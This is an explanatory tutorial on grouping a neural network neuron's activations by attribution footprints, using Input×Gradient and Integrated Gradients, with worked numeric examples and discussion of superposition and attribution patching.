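# Grouping a neuron's activations by what drives them: Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP

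## Why a neuron's activations need grouping

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of small units called neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those neurons compute. This is simplest when a neuron stands for one thing a person could name, such as a curve, a dog's head or a date. Many neurons instead fire for two or more unrelated things, so anyone who wants to describe such a neuron first has to sort the occasions on which it fires. One way is to calculate which earlier parts of the network caused the neuron to fire on each occasion, then group the occasions with similar causes.

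### Neurons, activations and gradients

A neuron takes the outputs of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined neuron by neuron, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the outputs of the layer below, w₁, w₂ and so on the weights, and b a constant, then

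a = ReLU(w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + b).

The number a is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when a is large. One neuron produces many activations for a single input. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a neuron is a channel, which applies the same weights at every position in the image and has one activation per position. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a neuron is one dimension of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, the part of each block that processes each token separately. It has one activation per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. An activation instance is a single firing of a neuron, at one position in an image or on one token in a text.

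The gradient of the activation is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope measures how fast the activation a would change if that input changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. For the neuron above, the slope for q₁ is w₁ while the neuron fires, and every slope is zero while the sum is negative. For pixels or tokens many layers back, software computes the slopes by backpropagation, which is also used to train the network.

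### Reading a neuron from its strongest examples

The usual way to interpret a neuron is to run a large dataset through the network, keep the inputs with the highest activations and look for what they have in common. Olah and colleagues also use feature visualization, in which an optimizer builds an artificial image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. For language models, much of the search for what the inputs share is now automated. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews pipelines in which a second language model receives the top texts, with the activation on each token, and writes a description.

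Looking at a neuron's strongest examples works well when the neuron has one meaning. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors whose strongest images were reliably curves in the expected orientation, and six other lines of evidence supported this reading. But the same network has a neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes another neuron of this kind, from an image classifier, whose strongest examples include both hairy dogs and mazes.

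A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might be detecting a shared property that people overlook. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, explains how to check. If the neuron tracked "sleekness", then snakes and ferrets should excite it too, and a large and varied set of images that excite it should contain some. According to the article, researchers who ran experiments of this sort found only cats and cars. The check can rule out a shared property that somebody has thought of, but it is less able to rule out one that nobody has a word for.

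By definition, a neuron is polysemantic only if the features it fires for are unrelated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) separates polysemantic neurons from "multifaceted" ones, which fire for many types of feature that may well belong together. The boundary between the two is not always clear. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk et al., 2023) describes a neuron that fires for underwater scenes and for scuba divers. The paper's procedure returned one group or two, depending on a distance threshold that the user sets.

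A list of top examples can mislead even a careful reader when one of a neuron's meanings is much rarer than the other. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) found a neuron in the small language model GPT2-small with almost 50 times as many examples of its main behaviour as of a second one. A reader who saw ten of these examples, picked at random, would miss the second behaviour about four times in five and reasonably conclude that the neuron has one meaning.

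Automatic labels can be wrong in the same way. OpenAI had labelled one neuron in layer 47 of the larger GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic". *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports that the neuron fires for quantities and time periods, for personal experiences and opinions, and for indefinite articles before nouns. PRISM always splits a neuron's examples into five groups, so it would produce several descriptions for any neuron. The evidence that this one responds to several things is how different its descriptions are.

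Polysemantic neurons are common, but their prevalence varies by network and layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that a layer in a real network often contains both polysemantic neurons and neurons that respond cleanly to one feature. It also notes that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth, and that neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed in a late layer of Inception V3, a related image network.

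### Superposition

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of the input, called features, than the layer has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

For example, two units whose values may be negative can share the storage of three features, A, B and C, if the features are assigned directions in the plane 120 degrees apart. The directions are (0.5, 0.87) for A, (0.5, −0.87) for B and (−1, 0) for C. The first unit then takes the value 0.5 for both A and B, although they have nothing in common. To recover A, a later neuron multiplies the two units' values by A's coordinates, adds the products and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 if only A is present. If only B is present, the sum is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. The scheme fails when A and B occur together, because the result for A drops to 0.5.

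So sharing neurons is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, gives the same two conditions, sparsity and some tolerance for interference. According to AISafety.info, n neurons can represent n features if each neuron has one meaning, while overlapping directions could represent a number that grows exponentially with n. The article adds that this bound doesn't account for whether the network can still compute with the features, so real networks may represent far fewer.

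Superposition is the leading explanation but probably not the only one. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) note that a network may also store concepts along directions that don't line up with its neurons, even when it has enough neurons. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result that chance collisions at random initialization can leave polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features.

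Sorting a neuron's activations does not require knowing which cause is at work, but sparsity still matters. Hesse and colleagues point out that superposition favours concepts that rarely occur together, such as a beak and a car mirror. If that is right, most activation instances are driven by a single concept, and it makes sense to put each instance in one group.

### Attribution, footprints and the working assumption

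Attribution gives each input or earlier unit a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output, here the neuron's activation. The vector of scores for one activation instance is called its footprint, and the units with large scores are its drivers. An input footprint has one score per pixel or token, while a previous-layer footprint has one per unit in the layer just below.

In an invented example, a neuron has five units below it, which detect fur, snouts, parallel lines, right-angled corners and blue sky. Its weights on them are, in order, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 0, and its constant is zero. Each unit's contribution is its value times its weight.

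| Picture | Values in the layer below | Activation | Footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog under a blue sky | (2, 1, 0, 0, 6) | 5 | (4, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Dog indoors | (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | (4, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Maze on paper | (0, 0, 1, 2, 0) | 5 | (0, 0, 1, 4, 0) |

The activation is 5 in all three cases, so it doesn't show that the neuron has two meanings. The two dogs have identical footprints, which share no driver with the maze's footprint.

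When a neuron directly sums the layer below, each input's exact contribution to the sum is its value times its weight. When other operations lie in between, the gradient replaces the weight. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP all do this, but differ in where they evaluate the gradient and what they compare the input with.

Grouping a neuron's activations by what drives them rests on an assumption that if two activations of the same neuron belong to different concepts, the network should have used different upstream circuits to produce them. A circuit is a part of the network, made up of units and their connections, that does a particular job. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption most plainly. Dreyer and colleagues similarly assume that every pure feature has its own circuit, and Hesse and colleagues assume that different concepts leave distinct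 patterns in the previous layer.

This assumption holds for the invented neuron because someone chose the weights, but it may not hold in a real network, where a unit below may itself be polysemantic and drive the neuron for both dogs and mazes. One can test the assumption by setting the fur and snout units to zero. If those units drive the dog cases, this should silence the neuron for dogs and leave its response to mazes at 5.

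The literature has no settled name for the footprint, which makes it easy to miss that several methods compute nearly the same thing.

| Work | Name for the footprint | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyer and colleagues | circuit, attribution vector | a score for each unit in the layer below |
| Hesse and colleagues | average relevance vector | the same kind of score, averaged over all images of one class |
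| Bağcı and colleagues | contribution vector | value times weight for each unit in the layer below, scaled to length 1 |
| Foote | neuron embedding | value times weight for each dimension of the vector that enters the MLP layer |
| Golimblevskaia and colleagues | contribution set | a list of the main contributors, without their scores |

Golimblevskaia and colleagues apply their method to the units of a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate an MLP layer. Their lists include attention heads, which move information between tokens.

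### Three ways to group activations

The most obvious way to group a neuron's examples is by how similar they look or read. PRISM, the language-model method that produced the GPT-2 XL example, collects 1,000 excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, turns each into a vector with a separate sentence-embedding model, and clusters the vectors. *NeuronScope* (2026) first breaks the texts into smaller segments, and it finds three patterns in one neuron of a Llama language model.

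Groups of this kind are easy to read, but the embedding model has no access to the neuron. An excerpt in PRISM runs to 512 tokens. If the neuron fires on a single article, such as "the", in the middle, the embedding still reflects mostly the topic of the whole passage. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that clustering by meaning ignores the mechanism that produced the activation. The same problem occurs with images. Dreyer and colleagues describe a neuron that seems to detect triangular shapes, both in toy windmills and in dogs' ears, but an embedding of the pictures separates the dogs from the windmills. That split may be enough for someone who wants to know which kinds of picture activate the neuron, but it is a wrong account of what the neuron detects.

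Another option is to compare the activations of a whole layer. O'Mahony and colleagues took the 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly, recorded all 2,048 channels of its layer for each image and clustered the results. One neuron's images formed a cluster of apples and a cluster of sports scenes. A third cluster, of three net-like images, fell below their minimum size of five. They then derived a direction in the layer's activation space from each cluster and asked eight people to pick an intruder among the images that scored highest along these directions. All eight chose correctly every time, so the groups do look coherent to people, at least for the first eight neurons of that layer.

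Whole-layer activations do come from the network itself, but they record everything in the picture, including what the neuron ignores. In the layer below the invented neuron, the raw activations for the two dogs are 6 apart because of the sky, while those for the indoor dog and the maze are only about 3.2 apart, so clustering would put the indoor dog with the maze. Dreyer and colleagues report the same distortion for a real neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, where aeroplanes and boats increase the distance between images.

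Grouping examples by what drove this neuron ignores units that have no influence on it, since they score zero however strongly they fire. Foote clustered examples across GPT2-small in two ways, first by the vector that enters the MLP layer and then by that vector times the neuron's weights. With the weights, the typical distance within a cluster fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73. This is encouraging, but the distances were measured in a different space for each method, and tighter clusters are not necessarily more correct. Foote's only evidence on correctness is an anecdotal impression of fewer errors.

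### The procedure

An analysis by drivers has five steps.

1. Choose activation instances. Many analysts take the 100 strongest. Foote instead kept the first 100 that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum, so as to catch behaviours that never come out on top. The dataset sets a limit here, because no later step can find a concept that is missing from it.
2. Compute a footprint for each instance, over the input or over the previous layer. Bağcı and colleagues then scale every footprint to the same length, so that two instances count as similar when the same units drove them in the same proportions, even if one fired harder.
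3. Cluster the footprints. Some algorithms need the number of groups in advance, and others infer it and may leave odd cases out.
4. Test the groups. A clustering algorithm can return groups for a neuron with one meaning too, so each group is only a candidate concept until some further evidence supports it.
5. Use them. An analyst can describe each group separately, assign a new input to the group with the nearest footprint, or rebuild the network so that each group has a neuron of its own.

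## Computing an Input×Gradient footprint

Input×Gradient is the simplest of the three methods. Each input's score is its value times the slope of the neuron's activation with respect to that input:

sᵢ = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

Here a is the neuron's activation, and xᵢ can be a pixel, one coordinate of a token's vector or the output of an earlier unit. When the inputs are hidden units, many papers call the same formula Gradient×Activation.

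To compute a footprint, an analyst runs the network forward on one input and stores the values at a chosen lower layer. The analyst then backpropagates from the neuron to that layer and multiplies each stored value by the corresponding gradient. Dreyer and colleagues call the backpropagation step a partial backward pass because it covers only the part of the network between the neuron's layer and the lower one.

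The score sᵢ estimates how far the activation would fall if the input xᵢ were zero and the other inputs kept their values. Setting xᵢ to zero changes it by −xᵢ, so if the slope stayed constant, the activation would change by −xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ, a fall of sᵢ. This is a first-order Taylor estimate, which replaces the true curve with its tangent line at the current input. The score is positive if the input raised the activation and negative if it lowered it.

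### One layer back, the footprint is exact

The estimate is exact when the neuron's value is a linear function of its inputs. This holds for the layer directly below if the neuron's value is taken before the ReLU. That value, the pre-activation z, is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant b (the bias). Each input's slope is then its weight, so its score is its value times its weight. An analyst who has the weights and the stored values of the layer below can multiply the two without running a backward pass. Bağcı and colleagues compute their footprints this way. They use only fully connected layers and convolutions that cover one position at a time, where each unit below has a single value per instance. A wider convolution has a separate weight for each position in a small neighbourhood, so each unit's score becomes a sum of several products.

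Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1 and weights (2, 1, 2, 1, 0) on the five units below it, which detect fur, snouts, grid lines, corners and sky. It fires four times.

| Instance | Values in the layer below | Activation | Footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dog indoors | (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | (4, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| B: grid on paper | (0, 0, 2, 1, 0) | 4 | (0, 0, 4, 1, 0) |
| C: dog under the sky | (2, 1, 0, 0, 5) | 4 | (4, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
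| D: wire fence against the sky | (0, 0, 2, 1, 5) | 4 | (0, 0, 4, 1, 0) |

Cosine similarity is a common measure of how alike two such vectors are. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if no position is non-zero in both.

| Pair | Cosine of the raw values | Cosine of the footprints |
|---|---|---|
| A and C (both dogs) | 0.41 | 1 |
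| B and D (both grids) | 0.41 | 1 |
| C and D (both with sky) | 0.83 | 0 |
| any other pair | 0 | 0 |

Sky distorts the comparison of raw values, as it did in the earlier maze example, so the dog under the sky is paired with the fence. Comparing footprints instead pairs the dogs with each other.

The gradient alone would not separate the instances either. One layer back, it consists of the weights, so it is (2, 1, 2, 1, 0) for all four. The footprints differ only because the gradient is multiplied by each instance's values.

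The scores in each footprint add up to 5, but the activation is 4 because it also includes the bias of −1, which belongs to no unit. The scores do add up to the change in the pre-activation z, which rises from −1 when every unit below is zero to 4 on these inputs. The ReLU turns that −1 into 0, so the neuron's output rises by only 4. Input×Gradient therefore lacks completeness in general, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) points out.

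The ReLU can make a single score wrong too. If the bias were −2 instead of −1, instance A would have an activation of 3. Removing the fur would lower the sum to −1 and the activation to 0, a fall of 3, but the score for fur would still be 4.

Ancona and colleagues show that Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and two other popular methods give identical scores for a purely linear function, provided that zero stands for "nothing present". These scores also equal the Shapley values from game theory, which credit each input with its average effect over all possible orders of adding the inputs. So an analyst who explains a neuron's pre-activation in terms of the layer below can use the method that needs the least compute without losing accuracy.

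Two complications can affect this simple case. The first is that different weights can describe the same neuron. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) discusses this for DNA, where exactly one of four inputs (A, C, G or T) is 1 at each position. A neuron with weights (3, 3, 3, 5) and no bias gives the same outputs as one with weights (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5) and a bias of 3.5, but the letter A scores 3 in the first version and −0.5 in the second. The paper recommends subtracting the average weight, which yields the second version. Transformers such as GPT-2 have the same ambiguity because they subtract the mean from a token's vector before it enters the MLP layer. The vector's entries then sum to zero, apart from a learned rescaling, so adding a constant to all the weights changes the footprint but not the neuron's output.

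The other complication is skip connections, which carry values directly past one or more layers. In residual networks such as ResNet, a common family of image classifiers, part of a neuron's input can arrive through a skip connection. A footprint over the last convolution's inputs leaves that part out, so it is worth checking that the scores and the bias add up to the pre-activation.

### Origins, and "attribution patching"

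Shrikumar and colleagues presented the multiplication in 2016 as a simple improvement to saliency maps, which colour each pixel by the size of its gradient. They used it mainly for comparison with their own method, DeepLIFT, which measures how each unit's activation differs from its activation on a reference input. Many later papers instead cite *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) for Input×Gradient, though that paper is mainly about a newer version of DeepLIFT.

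The 2016 paper also proves a link to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the source of the term "relevance vector". LRP starts with a neuron's activation and passes it down layer by layer as relevance. It splits each unit's relevance among the unit's inputs in proportion to value times weight, dividing by the unit's total. The unit's relevance is proportional to that total, so the two cancel. Through any number of ReLU layers, this leaves the lowest unit's value times a sum over active paths of the product of the weights along each path. That sum is the gradient, so the result is value times gradient. The equivalence holds for the basic LRP rule with biases included in the totals, but not for many other LRP rules. Dreyer and colleagues rely on it when they describe their footprints in LRP terms but compute Gradient×Activation.

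In research on language models, the same calculation goes by the name of attribution patching. It approximates an experiment called activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on two similar prompts, copies one internal value from the second run into the first, and measures how the output changes. This takes a separate forward pass for every component. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the name for a linear estimate of the result:

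estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a

In this formula, a is the component's value on the first prompt, a′ is its value on the second, and F is the chosen output, such as the difference between the scores of two possible next words. When a′ = 0, the formula gives Input×Gradient with the sign reversed. *AtP* (2024) traces the underlying expansion to work by Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017) that predates the technique's name. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, used the technique to estimate the importance of every connection in a model's computational graph from two forward passes and one backward pass.

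The names for these methods overlap, which can cause confusion. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses "input-times-gradient" for the version that subtracts a unit's activation on a second prompt, while Bağcı and colleagues call their method attribution patching but rank units by gradient times activation. The choice of baseline changes the footprint. Every unit with a non-zero activation and gradient gets a non-zero score against a baseline of zero, but if the baseline is a second input, a unit with the same activation on both inputs scores zero, however strongly it fires. An analyst who reads "Input×Gradient" in a paper should check which baseline was subtracted.

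### Accuracy over longer distances

When several layers lie between the input and the neuron, the slope can change as the input changes, so the scores become estimates. Most of the direct evidence on their accuracy comes from attribution patching, where researchers can compare the estimate with the real effect.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a dominant quadratic term and a remainder. One extra calculation can supply the quadratic term. The error may also be concentrated in a few components. On GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error, and that components with large errors on one set of prompts tended to have large errors on another.

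The estimate fails altogether in some models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on two models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In one, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate predicted the largest positive effect for one type of change to the instruction, but the measured effect was negative.

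These studies measured effects on a model's final output, often many layers away, and replaced values with those from another prompt, so their numbers don't carry over directly to footprints. But a footprint over pixels or tokens for a neuron deep in the network also crosses many non-linear steps, while one over the layer directly below crosses at most one. A sensible precaution for longer distances is to take a few instances, set their top-scoring inputs to zero one at a time, and compare each fall in activation with the input's score. An input can also matter when its slope is near zero (saturation), which is the main reason for the methods in the next section.

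### Which activation instances to use

The formula leaves several choices to the analyst, and three methods for image networks differ in these choices. All three attribute a neuron's activation to the layer directly below.

| | Dreyer and colleagues | Hesse and colleagues | Bağcı and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | the 100 images with the highest peak activation | all training images of a class, averaged | the 400,000 strongest single positions |
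| Number explained | the neuron's activation | its activation summed over all positions | its pre-activation at one position |
| Scaling | none mentioned | cosine similarity ignores length | every footprint scaled to length 1 |

Dreyer and colleagues rank images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by the neuron's highest activation at any position in the image, so each image counts once. A small set of top-ranked images is easy to inspect and leaves out weak activations, which are often hard to interpret, but it can miss rare concepts. If one meaning is 50 times as common as the other, as in the case Foote found, and both activate the neuron equally strongly, the top 100 images would contain about two examples of the rarer meaning, fewer than O'Mahony and colleagues' minimum of five.

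Bağcı and colleagues use a much larger set of activations, arguing that it may capture more of the concepts a neuron encodes. They sample two positions from each of roughly 1.28 million ImageNet training images and keep the 400,000 that activate the neuron most. This is about one in six of the sampled positions, so the set includes activations far below the neuron's maximum. They treat two positions from the same image as separate entries, because different regions of an image can show different things.

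Hesse and colleagues select images by class label instead of activation strength and average the footprints over all images of a class. Averaging removes much of the noise from individual images. But it requires labels, and if the neuron responds to two different things within one class, the average blends their footprints.

The top 100 activations are enough to find out whether a neuron has an obvious second meaning. They are weak evidence that it has no others, because a concept that produces only moderate activations would not appear in the sample.

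### Which number to explain

The analyst takes the gradient of a single number, which can be the neuron's value before its non-linear function (the pre-activation) or after it (the activation). With a ReLU, both give the same footprint when the neuron fires, because the ReLU's slope is then 1. When the neuron is silent, the activation's footprint is all zeros, but the pre-activation still has a non-zero footprint.

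Many transformers use smooth variants of the ReLU, whose slope depends on the input. For drivers one layer back, the slope multiplies every score by the same factor, so the proportions between scores don't change. If the slope is positive, as it is when the neuron fires strongly, scaling each footprint to length 1 removes this factor.

The choice matters more for functions that level off. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of two inputs that are added and then passed through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If one input is 100 and the other 0, DeepLIFT gives the first a score of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25, because they share a rise that cannot exceed 0.5. Input×Gradient has a worse problem, since the sigmoid is almost flat at such values and the scores would be close to zero in both cases. Before the sigmoid, an input of 100 scores 100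 in both cases. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore advise computing the scores for the value before the final non-linear function. This is good advice for footprints in general, because it also makes the one-layer case exact.

In a convolutional network, an analyst can explain the neuron's activation at one chosen position, its largest activation in the image, or the sum of its activations over all positions. The footprint of the largest activation is the footprint at the position where it occurs. The footprint of the sum is the sum of the footprints at all positions where the neuron fires, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

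Suppose one photograph contains both a dog and a wire fence, and the invented neuron fires at 4 for each. The two separate footprints are (4, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4, 1, 0), with a cosine of 0. Their sum, (4, 1, 4, 1, 0), has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, so it doesn't fit well in either cluster. Hesse and colleagues use the sum, which suits their purpose because they study the last layer before the classifier of a ResNet, where the network itself averages each neuron's activations over all positions. Explaining one position at a time is safer for finding out what a neuron detects. For text, the equivalent is to explain the activation on a single token.

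### Which layer to attribute to

A footprint over the pixels is easy to display as a heat map, but comparing pixel footprints across images doesn't work, because each entry belongs to a fixed place in the picture and the same object can appear anywhere. For example, a neuron that fires for two bright pixels side by side might have the footprint (3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0) on a six-pixel strip with the bright pair on the left, and (0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3) on a strip with the pair on the right. The cosine of these footprints is 0, although the neuron responded to the same thing in both strips. Conversely, a dog and a maze that both fill the middle of their pictures can have overlapping footprints. Clustering pixel footprints would therefore mostly sort images by where the object is.

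Token footprints have the same problem when we compare one neuron's activations across many texts, since the seventh token of one text doesn't correspond to the seventh token of another. *ADAG* (2026) computes such footprints as the share of a neuron's activation due to each token in a prompt, leaving out the marker that opens every text. But it aims to group different neurons with similar roles, and the footprints of two neurons that process the same prompt line up because they cover the same tokens.

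In a footprint computed on the layer below the neuron, each entry belongs to a unit instead of a place. If one of those units detects fur, its score goes into the same entry whether the dog is on the left or on the right, so all three image methods cluster previous-layer footprints. Pixel footprints are still useful for viewing the results. Dreyer and colleagues use them to crop each picture to the part that activated the neuron. They blur the pixel scores slightly and cut away the regions where the scores are near zero.

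In a transformer, "the layer below" depends on which part of the MLP layer is being explained, because the layer has two stages. The first expands the token's vector into a larger set of hidden units, and the second combines these into an output vector. Foote explains the hidden units, for which the layer below is the vector that enters the MLP. Bağcı and colleagues explain the output dimensions instead, so their layer below is the hidden units. In the image transformer DINOv2, each of the 768 output dimensions has a footprint over 3,072 hidden units.

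An analyst could extend the footprint back through several layers. This might separate two concepts that drive the neuron through the same unit in the layer below, but the scores for the more distant layers would no longer be exact. Dreyer and colleagues leave open whether clustering these larger circuits works better.

### Pooling over positions

In a convolutional network, the units below also have one value per position, so the raw scores form a map for each unit. To obtain one number per unit, the analyst adds up the scores in its map:

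sᵢ = Σₚ qᵢ(p) · ∂a/∂qᵢ(p)

Here p runs over the positions. Hesse and colleagues pool this way, and Shrikumar and colleagues similarly add up each pixel's scores over the red, green and blue channels.

Multiplying each value by the slope at its position before adding over the image keeps irrelevant activity out of the score. A unit may fire strongly in a corner of the image that has no influence on the neuron, but the slope there is zero, so the product is zero too. If the analyst instead averages the values over the whole image and then multiplies by an average slope, the activity in that corner counts toward the score, and the sky problem returns.

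Taking the largest score in each map instead of the sum underweights units that contribute a little at many positions, and the scores no longer add up to the total. If the convolution has kernel size 1 and there is only one position to explain, only one entry in each map can be non-zero, so no pooling is needed.

### Signs

A unit with a negative score lowered the activation. Saliency maps often show only the positive scores, as in Shrikumar and colleagues' comparison of methods on photographs. For grouping, it is simplest to keep the signs. Deleting the negative scores loses information, because two concepts may share their positive drivers but differ in what suppresses the neuron.

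Taking absolute values treats a unit that excites the neuron like one that inhibits it. In the common case where footprints are computed one layer back and that layer ends in a ReLU, this doesn't change the cosine between them. The layer's values are never negative, so each unit's score has the same sign as its weight in every instance. The cosine therefore can't be below 0 in this case, even if the signs are kept. Further back in the network, or with activation functions that allow negative values, a unit's score can change sign from one instance to the next, and absolute values would then hide a real difference.

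### Scaling each footprint to length 1

The last decision is whether to divide each footprint by its length. Without this step, weak activations have short footprints, which lie close together regardless of what drove the activations.

The invented neuron shows how this can go wrong. A faint dog, with values (0.8, 0.4, 0, 0, 0), gives an activation of 1 and the footprint (1.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0). A faint grid gives the footprint (0, 0, 1.6, 0.4, 0). Before scaling, the faint dog's footprint is closer to the faint grid's, at a straight-line distance of 2.33, than to that of the clear dog in instance A, at 2.47. After scaling, the two dogs' footprints are identical, and the distance between dog and grid is 1.41, the largest possible for footprints without negative products.

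When two footprints are scaled to length 1, the squared distance between them equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so an algorithm that uses ordinary distances compares their directions. This scaling is hard to avoid with 400,000 instances of widely varying strength, as in Bağcı and colleagues' work. It matters less for the top 100 instances, whose activations tend to be similar in strength.

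In real networks, the cosine between unrelated concepts is rarely as close to 0 as in the example. Hesse and colleagues found a channel in ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, and the average footprints of the two classes had a cosine of 0.47. They treated anything below 0.5 as a sign of polysemanticity. That threshold is a judgement call, and a channel just above it could easily respond to two unrelated concepts as well.

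Scaling also amplifies noise. A weak activation may come from many small contributions that have little to do with any concept, and scaling gives its footprint as much weight as a clear example's. An analyst who uses a wide range of activations should try several minimum activation levels and check whether the same groups appear.

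## Computing the footprint with Integrated Gradients or GradientSHAP

Input×Gradient uses the slope only at the input itself. If the activation has levelled off there, which is called saturation, the slope and the score are both close to zero, even if the input made the neuron fire. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP avoid this problem by using slopes at many points between the input and a baseline, a reference input that represents "nothing present".

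Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients and illustrated saturation with the function s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). It rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1 and is flat from then on. Adding a second input gives an invented neuron:

h = s(x₁) + x₂

At x = (2, 0.5) the activation is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The slope is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the Input×Gradient footprint is (0, 0.5). The footprint assigns 0 to x₁ even though setting x₁ to zero would lower the activation by two thirds, from 1.5 to 0.5.

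This can put activations with different causes in the same group. Suppose the same neuron receives (0, 1.5). The activation is again 1.5, but now all of it comes from x₂. The Input×Gradient footprint is (0, 1.5), which has a cosine similarity of 1 with (0, 0.5), so a clustering algorithm that compares directions would treat the two as the same case.

Saturation doesn't affect a pre-activation's footprint over the layer directly below, which is exact. It matters for pixels, tokens and units several layers down.

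### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For a neuron with activation a, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂a/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the integral is the average slope. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote the formula for a network's output, but it works for any number the network computes. For example, *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) applies it to a selected set of hidden units in an image classifier to find which pixels activated them.

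With a baseline of (0, 0), the path for the invented neuron consists of the points (2α, 0.5α). The slope for x₁ is 1 in the first half of the path, where x₁ is below 1, and 0 in the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so the score for x₁ is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The slope for x₂ is 1 throughout, so its score is 0.5. The footprint is therefore (1, 0.5). The second instance's footprint is still (0, 1.5), so the cosine between the two footprints falls from 1 to 0.45.

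A computer approximates the integral by a sum over m points on the path:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂a/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), with k = 1, …, m

How large m needs to be depends on how much the slopes vary. Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which helps to settle this. The exact scores add up to the difference between the activation at the input and the activation at the baseline:

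Σᵢ IGᵢ = a(x) − a(x′)

In the example, the scores add up to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which equals h(2, 0.5) − h(0, 0). If the sum uses too few points m, the two sides usually differ. With five steps, the scores are (0.8, 0.5), which add up to 1.3. With 25 steps, they are (0.96, 0.5), and their total of 1.46 is within 3% of the correct value.

Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so non-linear. They recommend comparing the two sides and raising m if the gap is too large. For a clustering analysis, this is worth checking on every instance, since a bad approximation could put an instance in the wrong group or make it look like an outlier.

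### How the total is divided

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂). With an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole path and small changes in x₂ have no effect. The Shapley values also add up to 1, but they give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

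The choice between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can change the groups. A neuron that fires only when two units below are both active behaves roughly like the minimum of their values. If those values are (1, 3) in one picture and (3, 1) in another, the Integrated Gradients footprints are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. A clustering algorithm would put the two pictures in different groups, although the neuron did the same thing both times. Input×Gradient has the same weakness. The Shapley footprint is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases.

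The switch can also be abrupt. At (1, 1.01) all the credit goes to x₁, and at (1.01, 1) it all goes to x₂. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) identifies a common class of functions for which a small change in the input can change the scores disproportionately. So two nearly identical images can have quite different footprints, and an analyst who finds two groups of similar images should check whether the drivers of both groups have to be active together.

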